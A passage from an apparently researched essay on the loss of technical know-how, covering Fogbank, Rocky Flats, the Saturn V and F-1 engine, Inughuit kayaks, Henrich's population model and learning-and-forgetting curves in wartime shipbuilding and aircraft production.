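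NNSA had been less critical a few months earlier. In a letter that GAO published, William Ostendorff, NNSA's second-in-command, told the auditors in December 2008 that the agency "generally agrees with the report". He also admitted that NNSA's funding priorities had kept it from fully carrying out its risk-reduction plan for one of the weapons. The letter does not prove that NNSA accepted the phrase about lost knowledge, because Ostendorff was replying to a classified version, which may have used different words, and he sent technical comments separately.

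By May 2009 the agency's spokesman, Damien LaVera, was denying that it had lost crucial skills. He also called keeping experienced weapons scientists and training new ones "an ongoing concern", according to *Program to refurbish aging nuclear warheads faces setbacks* (2009), a Los Angeles Times article copied on the blog LANL: The Rest of the Story.

Other commentators blamed bad management. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public* (2009) argued that the auditors had found a badly run programme rather than a lack of technical expertise. Lewis also thought NNSA had managed Fogbank badly, but saw no reason to doubt the agency's ability to maintain the country's nuclear weapons. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* concluded that restarting production had only required NNSA to give it some emphasis.

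All of these people had a stake in the answer. NNSA has to vouch for the warheads, so it had a reason to deny that it had forgotten how to make part of one. Its critics were also arguing about whether to build new warheads. Nuclear Watch New Mexico recalled that supporters of a proposed new design, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, had used the loss of Fogbank to argue that refurbishing old warheads would not work in the long run. If the problem was management, NNSA could fix it without building new weapons.

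There is good evidence that management caused the delay. The plant opened about a year late and the first warhead was a year late, and GAO noted how closely the two delays matched. If the plant had opened on time, staff would probably have found the bad batches earlier and had more time to investigate. More work in the pilot plant might also have helped, and a substitute developed from 2000 onwards might have been ready when Fogbank failed.

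But even a plant that opened on time would have received the cleaner ingredient. Better management could have kept the loss from delaying the warheads, but engineers would still have had to find out about the impurity. The claim that the auditors found no lack of expertise is also wrong. In their summary, they wrote that NNSA knew it "lacked the knowledge, expertise, and facilities" to make Fogbank.

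NNSA's denial is correct in a narrow sense. The agency could not have forgotten the impurity's role, because nobody had ever known it, and the surviving records were good enough to reconstruct most of the process. The agency's main defence is that any new production line for such a material has problems like these. But that supports the auditors, because an organisation that has to work out a process again as though it were new has lost the ability to run it.

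All four questions indicate that Fogbank was a genuine loss, though perhaps a short one. Y-12 had made Fogbank to the required standard, and nobody else is known to have made it after production there stopped. When people tried to repeat the process, they failed, and they needed new research to succeed. The clear evidence of failure covers only March 2007 to spring 2008. The ability may have disappeared years earlier, but nobody could try to make Fogbank at full scale until the new plant opened in about 2006. Calling it an eight-year struggle to rediscover a recipe exaggerates the technical difficulty.

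Such a loss can easily go unnoticed. When NNSA refurbished another weapon, the B61 bomb, it planned to reuse a plastic it no longer made. Tests suggested that the old plastic would fail under certain conditions, so NNSA spent $11 million trying to develop a better one, but the new plastic would not keep the required shape. Then the military decided it no longer needed the bomb to work under those conditions, and NNSA took enough of the original plastic from bombs it was dismantling. GAO did not report any attempt to make the old plastic again, so the episode doesn't show whether NNSA still could.

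### Rocky Flats

Rocky Flats, a weapons plant near Denver, is a partial test of whether better records would have helped. It made up to 2,000 pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear warheads, each year until 1989. Unlike the makers of Fogbank, it left extensive records of how it made them.

Those records have not been enough to bring back production on that scale. Over roughly the next twenty-five years, the United States made only 29 pits for its stockpile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapon "Pit" Production*. The defence act for 2015 required NNSA to show in 2027 that it could make pits at a rate of 80 a year, a small fraction of what Rocky Flats once made. In October 2024, NNSA announced the first stockpile-ready pit for a new version of the W87.

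The low output does not show that the records were useless. Los Alamos, which took over the work, has limited floor space, and safety rules restrict how much radioactive material its plutonium building can hold. Better instructions would not remove either limit. The government also had thousands of old pits and little need for new ones for much of that time.

The 29 pits also don't show how much the records helped. Los Alamos had worked with plutonium since the Second World War, so it had experienced people who could interpret the Rocky Flats records. The Fogbank team had few records and almost none of the original experts. Separating the effect of records from the effect of experience would require a plant with good records and no experienced staff.

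## The Saturn V and the difference between lost skill and ended production

The Saturn V, the three-stage rocket that carried American astronauts to the Moon, flew 13 times between 1967 and 1973. According to a popular story, NASA lost or destroyed the blueprints and could not build another. Some people who think NASA faked the Moon landings add that it destroyed the blueprints to hide the fact that the rocket never worked.

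In 2000, NASA responded to the story that the Saturn V blueprints had been lost. It said they exist on microfilm at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, according to Moon Hoax Debunked's *How is it possible that the Saturn V blueprints have been lost* (2017). The federal archives near Atlanta held another 2,900 cubic feet (82 cubic metres) of Saturn documents. The National Archives' *Description of Records of the National Aeronautics and Space Administration* lists blueprints, specifications and reports of engine firings among them.

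The story is partly right, though. The Space Review's *Thunder in a bottle*, which draws on the Atlanta records and visits to four other archives, reports that the surviving documents have considerable gaps and that a complete set never existed. Different companies built the stages, and each kept most of its detailed paperwork without sharing it with the others. They had to preserve it after their contracts ended only if the contracts required it.

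NASA also planned to destroy some of the Saturn records it still had. Its *Request for Records Disposition Authority*, from about 1991, assigned the drawings, specifications and progress reports in the Saturn boxes in Atlanta to the National Archives permanently. Test data, quality-control files, component logbooks and stage assembly logs were apparently due for destruction in January 1997. The form does not show whether they were destroyed. If they were, the archive kept the records of what the designers intended but lost many of the records of how individual parts turned out. Records of that second kind might have shortened the search for Fogbank's missing impurity.

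The engines fared better. Rocketdyne, the Californian company that made them, recorded how it had built the F-1, the first-stage engine, in twenty volumes on parts such as injectors, valves and electrical cables. Staff also taped interviews with the people who had designed and made the engine, asking which parts had been difficult and what tricks they had learned. The space historian Dwayne Day writes in *Burning thunder* that NASA's wider effort to preserve knowledge covered many of the rocket's components. The plans for the J-2, the hydrogen-burning engine of the upper stages, also survived.

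Interviews could not capture what the experts did without realising it. But Rocketdyne's successors also had engines to examine, because NASA kept five F-1s in storage and ten more on rocket stages it put on display.

### What the F-1 drawings leave out

Each Saturn V had five F-1 engines, and each F-1 produced about 1.5 million pounds of thrust (6.7 million newtons). A small burner called the gas generator made hot gas to spin a turbine, and the turbine drove pumps that pushed almost three tons of kerosene and liquid oxygen a second into the thrust chamber, where they burned.

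The thrust chamber shows how much of the engine depended on the people making it. Its wall was made of metal tubes, and the fuel flowing through them kept the wall from melting. According to the Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution*, workers used hydraulic pressure to form 178 main tubes. They fitted the tubes together in the shape of a bell and brazed them in a furnace, heating the assembly until a filler metal melted and ran into the joints while the tubes stayed solid. They then welded on two large ring-shaped pipes, one to feed in the fuel and one to carry away the turbine's exhaust.

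A drawing can specify the shape of each tube and the position of each weld, but not how to keep a long seam from warping as it cools or what a joint looks like in the furnace when it is about to go wrong. Some of this knowledge was written down. A November 1965 report, *Furnace Brazing the F-1 Thrust Chamber for Apollo*, survives in a university archive in Huntsville. But the engine was still essentially hand-crafted, as Day puts it in *A mighty thunderous silence*, and one major section had 5,600 separate parts.

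Many people can weld and braze rocket parts today, but nobody has recent practice doing it on an F-1. The drawings don't show how long a good welder would need to get it right.

There is little good evidence for the common claim that workers also adjusted each engine individually and never wrote the changes down, though it is plausible for something made by hand. *Update on Risk Reduction Activities for a Liquid Advanced Booster* (Crocker, 2017) describes a team that took an F-1 turbopump apart and measured it to compare the pump "as-built" with the drawings. The team evidently did not assume that the two would match, but this was a sensible precaution and does not prove that there were any unrecorded adjustments.

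Many of the original suppliers and tools are also gone. A forum thread, *Why are there no Saturn 5 rocket plans*, quotes Paul Shawcross, of NASA's Office of Inspector General, as saying that the real obstacle to rebuilding the Saturn V was the "hundreds of thousands of parts that are simply not manufactured any more". The contractors scrapped the tooling, including frames big enough to hold fuel tanks ten metres across. NASA removed the kerosene tanks and pipes from one of the launch pads when it converted the pad for the Space Shuttle.

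As with the new Fogbank plant, relearning would be the smaller part of the cost of replacing all this. The missing suppliers are a more serious problem if one of them used a process it never described to anyone else, because NASA might not find out until the replacement part failed.

### Attempts to revive the engine

In 1992, while NASA was studying rockets for a possible return to the Moon, Rocketdyne worked out how it could restart production of the F-1 engine. It proposed building the F-1A, a more powerful version that it had already demonstrated on two engines. The company found 248 current employees and 76 available retirees with F-1 experience. It estimated that restarting production would cost $315 million in 1991 dollars, including $100 million for four test engines and a spare. Later engines would cost $15 million each if NASA ordered at least forty. Developing the original F-1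 had cost $1.77 billion in the same dollars, more than five times the estimate for the restart.

The estimate came from the company that would have won the order, and it apparently left out the work of returning the special test stands to use. Nobody found out whether it was right, because NASA never carried out its plans for the Moon. The head count is more useful, because it shows that nearly twenty years after the last Saturn V flew, more than 300 people who had worked on its main engine could still have helped to make one. Rocketdyne had also already restarted production of engines for the Delta rocket in 1989, after a gap of 21 years.

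This reserve of experience did not last. An engineer who was thirty during the first Moon landing was in their early fifties in 1992 and their seventies by 2012, when NASA took a new interest in the F-1. NASA was then developing the Space Launch System (SLS), a new heavy rocket that would eventually need stronger boosters.

At Marshall, a small team of young engineers, none of them old enough to have seen an F-1 fly, got out the drawings and data and began studying one. SpaceRef's *NASA Engineers Resurrect And Test Mighty F-1 Engine Gas Generator* (2013) describes how they removed the gas generators from two old engines, one stored at Marshall and the other at the Smithsonian museum in Washington. NASA had intended the Smithsonian's engine for Apollo 11 but grounded it after a problem during a test, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *NASA testing vintage engine from Apollo 11 rocket*.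 The team cleaned the parts, scanned them to make 3D computer drawings, and made some new pieces for their gas generator test.

On 10 January 2013 they fired a gas generator for 20 seconds. It produced about 31,000 pounds of force, almost a third of the thrust of a complete Merlin 1C, an engine SpaceX built for its Falcon 9 rocket. Ten more firings in February and March totalled 235 seconds. The generator ran steadily at settings from 63 to 100 per cent of full power, and its performance agreed with the old data.

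The engineers had good records but no experience with the engine, which is close to the combination that was missing at Rocky Flats. But they also had the original hardware. The 1960s staff, whose skills might have disappeared, had built the gas generator, so firing it showed that newcomers could understand, restore and run an old part, but not that they could make a new one.

The tests were partly a training exercise. In NASA's *World's Most Powerful Engine Blazes Path for Space Launch System Advanced Propulsion*, the head of Marshall's propulsion department called kerosene "a propellant we haven't tested with in some time". NASA's younger engineers had worked mostly on hydrogen engines. The lapse did not extend to the whole industry, because SpaceX's Merlin engine also burns kerosene.

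Dynetics, a Huntsville engineering company, and Rocketdyne, which became Aerojet Rocketdyne in 2013, were responsible for making new parts. In October 2012 they received a $73.3 million contract to study boosters that would each use two modernised engines, called F-1Bs. Crocker, who worked for Dynetics, describes how they made a new injector, the part that sprays fuel and oxygen into the gas generator.

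A 3D printer built the core of the injector by melting metal powder with a laser, which saved months of machining. The printer was too small to make the ring that distributes the fuel, so the team made the ring separately, welded it to the core, machined the assembly and tested it under pressure. In June 2014 Marshall ran water through the injector to check the flow. In September 2015 it fired the injector on the stand it had used in 2013, and the results matched those of the original very closely. The valve and the burner body were still the old ones. NASA cautioned that much was unknown about whether printed engine parts would be reliable enough for crewed rockets.

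The team made less progress with the rest of the engine. They cast new turbine blades and a new housing for the liquid-oxygen pump, and finished most of the drawings for a new combustion chamber. NASA then ran short of money for the work and cancelled a plan to run the gas generator and turbopump together, and the team never built the chamber. There had been no plan at that stage to test a complete F-1B.

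They had not tried to revive the hand-crafting either. The F-1B's combustion chamber would have had a liner machined from a single block of metal instead of the wall of tubes. The design omitted the turbine exhaust ring, one of the most expensive parts of the original. The designers reduced the section with 5,600 parts to 40 by casting a few large pieces instead of welding many small ones. When the original engine started, each step mechanically triggered the next, whereas a computer would have controlled the F-1B's start. The F-1B would also have been more powerful than the F-1, and operators could have reduced its thrust during flight.

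The F-1B was therefore a replacement for the old skills, much as laboratory machines replaced the manual skill that PCR once required. Engineers can accept a replacement for a rocket engine more easily than one for Fogbank, because they can test-fire the engine until they trust it.

### Losing a product and losing an ability

The Saturn V worked, which answers the first of the four questions. Crocker counts no failures among the 65 F-1 engines that flew. The answer to the second question depends on what "the ability" means. Production of this rocket ended everywhere, but its makers and their competitors went on building other large rockets and engines.

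The case for loss is weakest on the third question, because nobody has tried to build a whole Saturn V and failed. The people who worked on individual parts of the F-1 mostly succeeded, and stopped when the money ran out. The evidence of loss is therefore weaker than for Fogbank. Without an attempt to build the whole rocket, the only answer to the fourth question is Rocketdyne's 1992 estimate, which assumed a workforce that has since mostly retired or died.

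On this evidence, the Saturn V was abandoned, but nobody has shown that the know-how for making it was lost. Some of that know-how has very probably faded. Day says that NASA and its contractors lost knowledge of the engines as people retired or forgot how to operate them. Vice's *Saturn V Got Us To the Moon, and Then Disappeared* goes further and suggests, in what it acknowledges is speculation, that the few people who understood how the whole rocket fitted together are gone. The worry is reasonable because work divided among several companies needs somebody who knows how the pieces affect one another, but only an attempt to rebuild the rocket could show how much knowledge is missing.

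Nobody is likely to try to rebuild the Saturn V exactly. As The Space Review points out, engineers now have lighter alloys, better welding methods and computer-controlled machines, so NASA would want a rocket that could do the same job rather than a copy of the old design. Building one would test a general ability, which people can keep after they have lost the means of making a particular product.

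Rockets flown since then suggest that the general ability survived. The SLS first flew on 16 November 2022 and sent an empty crew capsule around the Moon. It produced more thrust at lift-off than the Saturn V, although NASA designed its first version to carry 70 tonnes to low orbit, compared with 118 for the Saturn V. In 2013 NASA had expected the first flight in 2017. Engineers relearning a faded skill could explain the five-year delay, but so could tight budgets or poor management, so the delay is weak evidence for any of them.

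The flight also didn't fully test the ability to make engines, because its four main engines, RS-25s, were left over from the Space Shuttle. Newly manufactured RS-25s have since passed their design certification review, according to a SpaceNews article that reads like the manufacturer's publicity. But RS-25 production had never stopped as completely as F-1 production. Shuttle engines flew many times, and refurbishing them needed many of the same people and facilities as making new ones. The RS-25 is therefore better evidence that related work keeps a skill alive than that a skill can survive decades of disuse.

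The J-2 had a longer gap. NASA and Rocketdyne developed a successor, the J-2X, with modern materials, and were testing complete engines by 2013, forty years after the last Saturn V flight. This shows that Rocketdyne could still produce a large hydrogen engine of the same general kind, but they had changed too much for it to show that anyone could have made the 1960s engine again.

SpaceX, which was founded in 2002 and was not one of the old contractors, first flew its Starship rocket in 2023, with roughly twice the thrust of the Saturn V. However, Starship's test flights up to the end of 2025 did not put a payload anywhere near the Saturn V's 118 tonnes into orbit. The Soviet Union's Energia, which flew in 1987 and 1988, could carry about 100 tonnes. The ability to send a crew capsule around the Moon exists today, but by the end of 2025 nobody had matched the Saturn V by putting 118 tonnes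 into orbit in a single launch. For most of the years since 1973, though, nobody had been paying for a rocket that could.

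## Small populations and the number of practitioners

The Polar Inuit, or Inughuit, of north-west Greenland stopped making kayaks, and for more than forty years none of them could build one. Unlike the Saturn V, the kayak was still needed after people stopped making it. The group numbered about 140 in the 1850s.

*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) gives the usual account of how an Inuit community lost several of its tools. An epidemic in the 1820s killed the older people, who knew the most, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions, so the tools were lost along with the people who knew how to make them. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 found no kayaks, bows or leisters (three-pronged fish spears). The snow houses lacked the long entrance tunnels that kept other Inuit warm. Hunters could not take caribou, could hunt seals for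 only part of the year, and caught few of the fish that filled the local streams. They remembered that their people had once had these tools, but could not make them. Around 1862, a party of Inuit from Baffin Island, in what is now Canada, arrived and reintroduced them.

### When and why the Inughuit lost the kayak

The epidemic of the 1820s came too late to have caused the Inughuit to lose kayaks, bows and leisters. The British explorer John Ross met them in 1818, and according to *Introducing the North Water* (Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow, 2018), they had none of the three when outsiders first reached them. If an epidemic was responsible, as some archaeologists think, it must have been an earlier one.

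The Danish archaeologist Therkel Mathiassen, in *Ethnology of the Greenland Eskimos*, thought the tools had been missing for several hundred years, probably because the district had so little wood. More recent evidence suggests a shorter gap. In *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century*, Walls, Knudsen and Larsen (2015) dated pieces of antler from a kayak that had been found north of the Inughuit settlements in 1921. The date was surprisingly recent, and they concluded that people in the region had hunted from kayaks until shortly before the colonial period.

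The shortage of wood was real, though. Jeppesen, Appelt and colleagues suggest in *Living in an oasis* (2018) that spreading sea ice cut off driftwood from the fifteenth century onwards, which would help explain why large skin boats disappeared from the area. In *Of Skin and Bones* (2024), Vitale and Grønnow re-examined the dogsled that Ross obtained in 1818, which was made of bones. But a tunnel into a snow house needs only snow, so a lack of wood cannot explain everything that was missing. The two causes could also have worked together. If a generation has no wood for kayaks, its children never see one built and cannot build one when the wood returns.

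The recovery is better documented. In 1903 a surviving immigrant told the explorer Knud Rasmussen that the newcomers had taught the Inughuit to build the tunnels, shoot caribou with a bow, spear fish, and make kayaks and hunt from them. The newcomers adopted the Inughuit sledge, which they thought better than their own. Boyd and his co-authors add that around 1900 the Inughuit kayaks were broad like those of Baffin Island, not slender like those of West Greenland, so the Inughuit had evidently learned a new tradition instead of reviving their old one.

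The Inughuit did lose this know-how, though the Inuit as a whole did not. No record survives of anyone trying to build a kayak and failing, so the third of the four questions has no direct answer. But the group had a strong motive to try. Its population fell from about 140 to about 100 between the mid-1850s and the early 1860s, which Hastrup and colleagues attribute partly to foreign diseases and perhaps partly to poor hunting equipment. The Inughuit regained the skill without research, because about sixteen people arrived who already knew how to build kayaks.

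### Henrich's model

An epidemic can end a skill within weeks. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that a small population can also lose one gradually, without any disaster, because it produces too few exceptional practitioners for others to copy.

In his model, each of N people has some level of skill at a task, such as making a fish spear. Everyone in the next generation tries to copy the best practitioner. Copying is hard, so the most common result falls short of the teacher's skill by an amount α, which is larger for more difficult skills. Results also vary, through luck, error or insight, by an amount that depends on β. A few learners therefore do better than their teacher, and the best of them becomes the teacher for the following generation.

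Henrich assumed that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. In this distribution the average lies 0.577β above the most common result, so the new generation's average is the old best minus α plus 0.577β. The best of N people is, on average, β ln N above the group's average, where ln is the natural logarithm. Putting these together gives the change in average skill per generation:

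$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta(0.577 + \ln N)$$

Skill improves when this is positive and declines when it is negative. The dividing line is a critical population size:

$$N^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$$

A group needs about 230 people to maintain a skill if a typical learner's shortfall is six times the spread (α/β = 6), and about 4,550 if it is nine times the spread. Each increase of one in this ratio multiplies the number of people needed by about 2.7. By this formula, 140 Inughuit could have maintained only skills with a ratio below about 5.5, even with no epidemic and plenty of wood.

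In the model, the typical learner is always worse than the teacher, whatever the population's size. A large population keeps its skill because it is more likely to include someone who learns unusually well. In practice, the decline in a small population would probably level off, since a cruder spear is easier to copy.

These thresholds are illustrations, because nobody has measured α and β for a real craft. Without measurements, it is too easy to explain any loss afterwards by saying the skill must have been hard. The result also depends on the distribution of skill. With a Gumbel distribution, the best of 10,000 people exceeds the best of 100 by about 3.6 standard deviations. With a bell curve, the gap is only about 1.3, so extra people help much less.

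The assumption that everyone copies the best practitioner matters even more. If children learn only from their parents, they start, on average, from the previous generation's average skill instead of its highest. The ln N term then drops out of the equation, so population size does not affect average skill.

### Tasmania

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia roughly 12,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island had perhaps 4,000 people and one of the simplest toolkits anthropologists have recorded, with about two dozen items. Tasmanians had no bone tools, fitted clothing, fish hooks or nets. Yet their ancestors had made bone tools. When the archaeologist Rhys Jones excavated caves at Rocky Cape in the 1960s, he also found many fish bones in the older layers and almost none from the last 3,800 years or so.

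Henrich argues that the flooding reduced the number of people a Tasmanian could learn from. With 4,000 people and a ratio of nine, average skill would fall by only 0.13β a generation, which fits a decline over thousands of years. Simpler skills would have survived or even improved, because a skill with a ratio of eight needs only about 1,700 people to sustain it.

Other archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up fishing for good reasons. Harry Allen pointed out in 1979 that people in a cold climate need fat, and that seals and seabirds provide plenty of it while fish provide little. The Tasmanians went on diving for shellfish and crayfish, and early European visitors reported that Tasmanians refused fish when offered it. That looks more like a preference or a taboo than an inability. The older fish bones also don't prove that anyone used hooks or nets, because people can catch fish in simple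 tidal traps.

In 2006 the anthropologist Dwight Read objected more broadly, arguing that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for the way they lived, and that differences in environment and mobility explain hunter-gatherers' tools better than population does. Henrich replied that Read had misunderstood the model. The Tasmanians may never have had some of the missing items, because mainland Australians may have developed them after the sea rose. An old claim that Tasmanians could not make fire is probably wrong. The historian Rebe Taylor reviewed the evidence in 2008 and thought it much more likely that they could.

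Tasmania is a weak case when judged by the four questions. Tasmanians certainly made bone tools and then stopped, but nobody knows whether they later tried to make them and failed. If they had used bone points mainly for sewing furs during the last ice age, a warmer climate could have removed the need. The evidence is therefore consistent with abandonment as well as with Henrich's model.

### The dispute over population size

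In 2016 Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard, Richard Cosgrove and Wil Roebroeks argued against the idea that population size explains changes in the complexity of past cultures. They argued that people in small societies learn largely from their parents or follow common practice, so models in which everyone copies the best practitioner do not describe them. They also found the archaeological and anthropological evidence for this idea weak.

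Henrich and several co-authors replied that the relevant number is how many people exchange information, which may be very different from the number living in one place. Hunter-gatherers visit other bands and can learn from them. A child may learn first from a parent and then improve by watching somebody better, which would make population size matter again. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. Archaeologists already struggle to estimate how many people lived in a region 5,000 years ago, and they would also have to estimate how often those people met.

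Comparisons between living or recently recorded societies give mixed results. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared fishing tools on ten Pacific island groups. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. But Yap had 43 kinds with fewer than 5,000 people, while the Trobriand Islands had only 19 with about 8,000. Among hunter-gatherers, the link between population size and tools is weaker. The people of Ammassalik in East Greenland numbered just over 400 when a Danish expedition reached them in 1884, yet they had some of the most elaborate hunting equipment on record.

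Madsen and Lipo (2014), in *Behavioral Modernity and the Cultural Transmission of Structured Information*, concluded from studies of this kind that population size may be a second-order effect that other factors often outweigh. This seems the fairest reading of the comparative evidence. A few hundred people can maintain elaborate tools if a dangerous climate gives them a strong enough reason to, but they remain vulnerable to an epidemic.

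### Group size in the laboratory

Experiments can vary the size of a group while holding the environment constant. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had 366 people play a computer game in groups of two, four, eight or sixteen. The players first saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. In each of fifteen turns, they chose which of the two to make, and they could learn from other members of their group. Larger groups lost less of what they had been shown, improved on it more often, and were more likely to keep both skills.

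In 2014, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues tested how the number of teachers affects learning across laboratory "generations". In their first experiment, beginners used image-editing software to reproduce a complicated picture and then passed on what they had learned. Some could learn from one person in the previous generation and others from five. After ten generations, skill had improved greatly among those with five teachers but not among those with one. The second experiment began with people trained to tie difficult knots. Skill declined in both conditions, but faster when each learner had only one teacher.

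The second experiment more closely resembles the loss of know-how because it began with experts. It varied how many teachers each learner had, not how many people could tie the knots. Five people who each teach only one successor therefore protect a skill less well than five who all teach every successor.

Other experiments have found no benefit from larger groups. In 2010 Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen had people make paper aeroplanes after seeing the work of one, two or three predecessors, and seeing more gave no advantage. In 2019 Nicolas Fay and colleagues ran a much larger version with 543 participants, who could inspect planes by one, two or four people from the previous generation. Flight distances improved over the generations only among those who saw one person's work. Participants who saw more planes had better ones available to copy, but they seem to have been less able to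 pick out and remember what made the best plane good.

The difference between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. A learner can throw a paper plane, see how far it goes, and improve by trial and error. A knot with a dozen steps is harder to work out alone. More teachers should therefore help most when experimenting is slow or expensive and the learner can tell which teacher is best. All these experiments lasted hours and used small groups, so they provide little evidence on whether a population of 4,000 is too small.

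### Sudden collapse

Henrich's equation describes average change and leaves out runs of bad luck. Wakano, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving genealogies in cultural evolution*, built a model in which chance is central. Each of N people dies at rate u, and a newborn who knows nothing replaces them. People invent new things at a constant rate. Each person also, at rate s, picks somebody at random and learns everything that person knows.

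In simulations, the population's stock of knowledge grew steadily, collapsed almost to nothing at an unpredictable moment, then began to grow again. This happens because learners acquire everything at once, so old knowledge is passed on as a single bundle. If y people in a population of N hold the bundle, others acquire it at a rate sy(N − y)/N, and holders die at a rate uy. When s is greater than u, the number of holders tends to stay near N(1 − u/s), but eventually a long enough run of deaths will bring it to zero.

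The expected time before the skill is lost rises very steeply with the population size, N. If people learn from somebody twice in an average lifetime, the average wait is about seventy lifetimes with 20 people and more than a hundred million lifetimes with 100. On this model, a few dozen extra people can make a serious risk negligible.

That is too reassuring for real populations, because the model assumes that deaths are independent. An epidemic, a bankruptcy or a round of redundancies can remove most practitioners at once. The model also assumes that learners acquire everything perfectly, which Wakano and colleagues admit is unrealistic. Still, it shows that a long period of steady growth is not evidence that a body of knowledge is safe.

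### Counting practitioners in a modern industry

Among a few hundred hunters, the total population is a rough guide to how many people can make a kayak. In a modern industry, it is almost useless. The United States had about 280 million people when NNSA set out to make Fogbank again in 2000, and almost none of them had ever made it. N must count only practitioners of the technique whom a learner can learn from. For frontier AI, that would exclude most people who only use or study the models.

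Even the number of specialists employed can be misleading, because industries divide up their work. Suppose a company has 3,000 engineers in 150 specialities, with 20 people in each. If the product needs every speciality, losing any one group of 20 may stop production. Hiring another 1,000 engineers doesn't make the existing specialities any safer if the new hires all work on new ones.

Secrecy also reduces N. If ten companies each employ 100 practitioners and share nothing, a learner can copy the best of only 100 people instead of the best of 1,000. In Henrich's equation, this lowers the change in average skill per generation by 2.3β. However, a technique kept at several separate companies can survive a disaster at any one of them, as the kayak survived on Baffin Island after the Inughuit lost it. Wakano and his co-authors note that the "individuals" in their model could stand for groups,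 so N might be the number of companies instead of the number of employees. The safest arrangement is probably several independent groups that still exchange staff and visit each other.

A company can also compensate for small numbers by teaching better. Madsen and Lipo simulated a population in which people could not copy a skill until they had mastered its prerequisites. The population's skills became richer the more often experts taught learners the step they were missing. In Henrich's terms, good teaching reduces α, as do accurate instruments and detailed records. The Moscow physicists, for example, were a single group and kept up their sapphire measurements for years. A modern skill with a small N is therefore not necessarily declining, though one closure could end it.

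Relying too heavily on a few experts creates a different problem. *Emergence of innovations in networked populations with reputation-driven interactions* (Gallarta-Sáenz, Pérez-Martínez and Gómez-Gardeñes, 2024) simulated 1,000 people who combined their knowledge to invent things. A moderate preference for working with the most accomplished people sped up discovery, but a strong preference concentrated knowledge in a small group and left most people without advanced skills. Nobody in the simulation dies or forgets, so it cannot show what happens once that group is gone. In a real company, those few people eventually retire, and a head count taken the year before would not have revealed the risk.

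## How fast unused skill decays

A firm that makes less of a product can get worse at making it, even if it keeps its staff and plant. Economists have estimated how quickly this happens, mostly from records of the labour used to build ships and aircraft. Their estimates range from no loss to a loss of a quarter of the firm's experience every month.

### Learning and forgetting as formulas

All these estimates start from the learning curve, the tendency of costs to fall as a producer gains experience. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, explains the version that aircraft makers used. The eighth plane took 80% as much labour to assemble as the fourth, and the hundredth took 80% as much as the fiftieth. In symbols:

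$$c = aE^{-b}$$

Here c is the cost of a unit, E is the producer's experience, a is the cost when E equals 1, and b is the steepness of the curve. If doubling E cuts cost by 20%, b is about 0.32. *Inside the Learning Curve* (Lapré, 2011) cites a survey of more than a hundred studies, which found that cost after a doubling ranged from 55% to 108% of its earlier level, so in some cases it rose.

In the simplest version, E is the number of units the firm has ever made, which can never fall. To allow for forgetting, economists let old experience fade:

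$$E(t) = \lambda E(t-1) + q(t-1)$$

The variable q is the number of units made in the previous month, and λ is the share of experience retained from one month to the next, so the forgetting rate is 1 − λ. Suppose a shipyard has experience worth 100 ships and retains 96% of it each month. If it completes five ships this month, its experience next month is 96 + 5 = 101, and if it completes none, its experience falls to 96.

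With forgetting, a firm that produces at a steady rate eventually stops improving. Its experience settles at q/(1 − λ), the level at which each month's output just replaces what fades. That is 25 months' worth of output if λ is 0.96, but only four months' worth if λ is 0.75. In the second case, a firm that has been building ships for three years has hardly more useful experience than one that has been building them at the same rate for one year. A high forgetting rate is therefore a strong claim, and anything that makes a factory more efficient when it is busy than when it is slack will look like rapid forgetting.

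### Liberty ships and the L-1011

During the Second World War, American shipyards built more than 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of one standard design. Many yards built them, starting on different dates and speeding up or slowing down at different times, so researchers can separate a yard's recent output from its total output.

*The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) used monthly figures from 16 shipyards to estimate λ, the share of its experience a yard keeps from one month to the next. The estimate was the value that best explained each yard's output given its labour. Recent production predicted productivity much better than total production did. The central estimate was that a yard kept about 75% of its experience each month, which would leave about 3% after a year without production. Yards that opened later started out more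 productive than the first ones had, so some know-how passed between yards. But once a yard was running, it seemed to gain nothing further from what the others were learning.

Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied the labour that went into each Lockheed L-1011 TriStar airliner. Lockheed delivered about forty in 1974 but fewer than ten in 1978, after demand collapsed. The labour needed for each aircraft had been falling, but it rose again as production slowed, which an ordinary learning curve cannot explain. Benkard estimated that Lockheed kept about 96% of its experience from one month to the next, or 61% over a year. He also allowed for a shorter, longer-range version introduced late in the programme, because experience with the older version helped only partly.

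Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the original records in the National Archives and found forgetting rates that were much lower than the earlier shipyard estimate and might well be zero. kingcnut, in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post about a 2025 book by the physicist César Hidalgo, gives Thompson's range as 3% to 6% a month, against 15% to 25% for Argote and her colleagues. kingcnut also says that a yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year at Thompson's rates, but that is true only near the top of the range, since a yard losing 3% a month would still have about 69% after a year.

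One reason for the difference is that Thompson's records let him account for changes in what the yards were building. Suppose a yard moves half its workers from Liberty ships to tankers. Its output of Liberty ships falls, and the disruption and unfamiliar work lower its productivity. A researcher who doesn't know about the tankers sees that the yard made fewer ships and then got worse at making them, and concludes that the yard had lost know-how.

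Estimates of how much the Liberty shipyards learned have the same weakness. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that these estimates changed once he included data on the yards' investment in equipment. A yard that buys better cranes produces more ships per worker, even if the workers have learned nothing. He also found that the yards had achieved some of their gains by letting quality fall.

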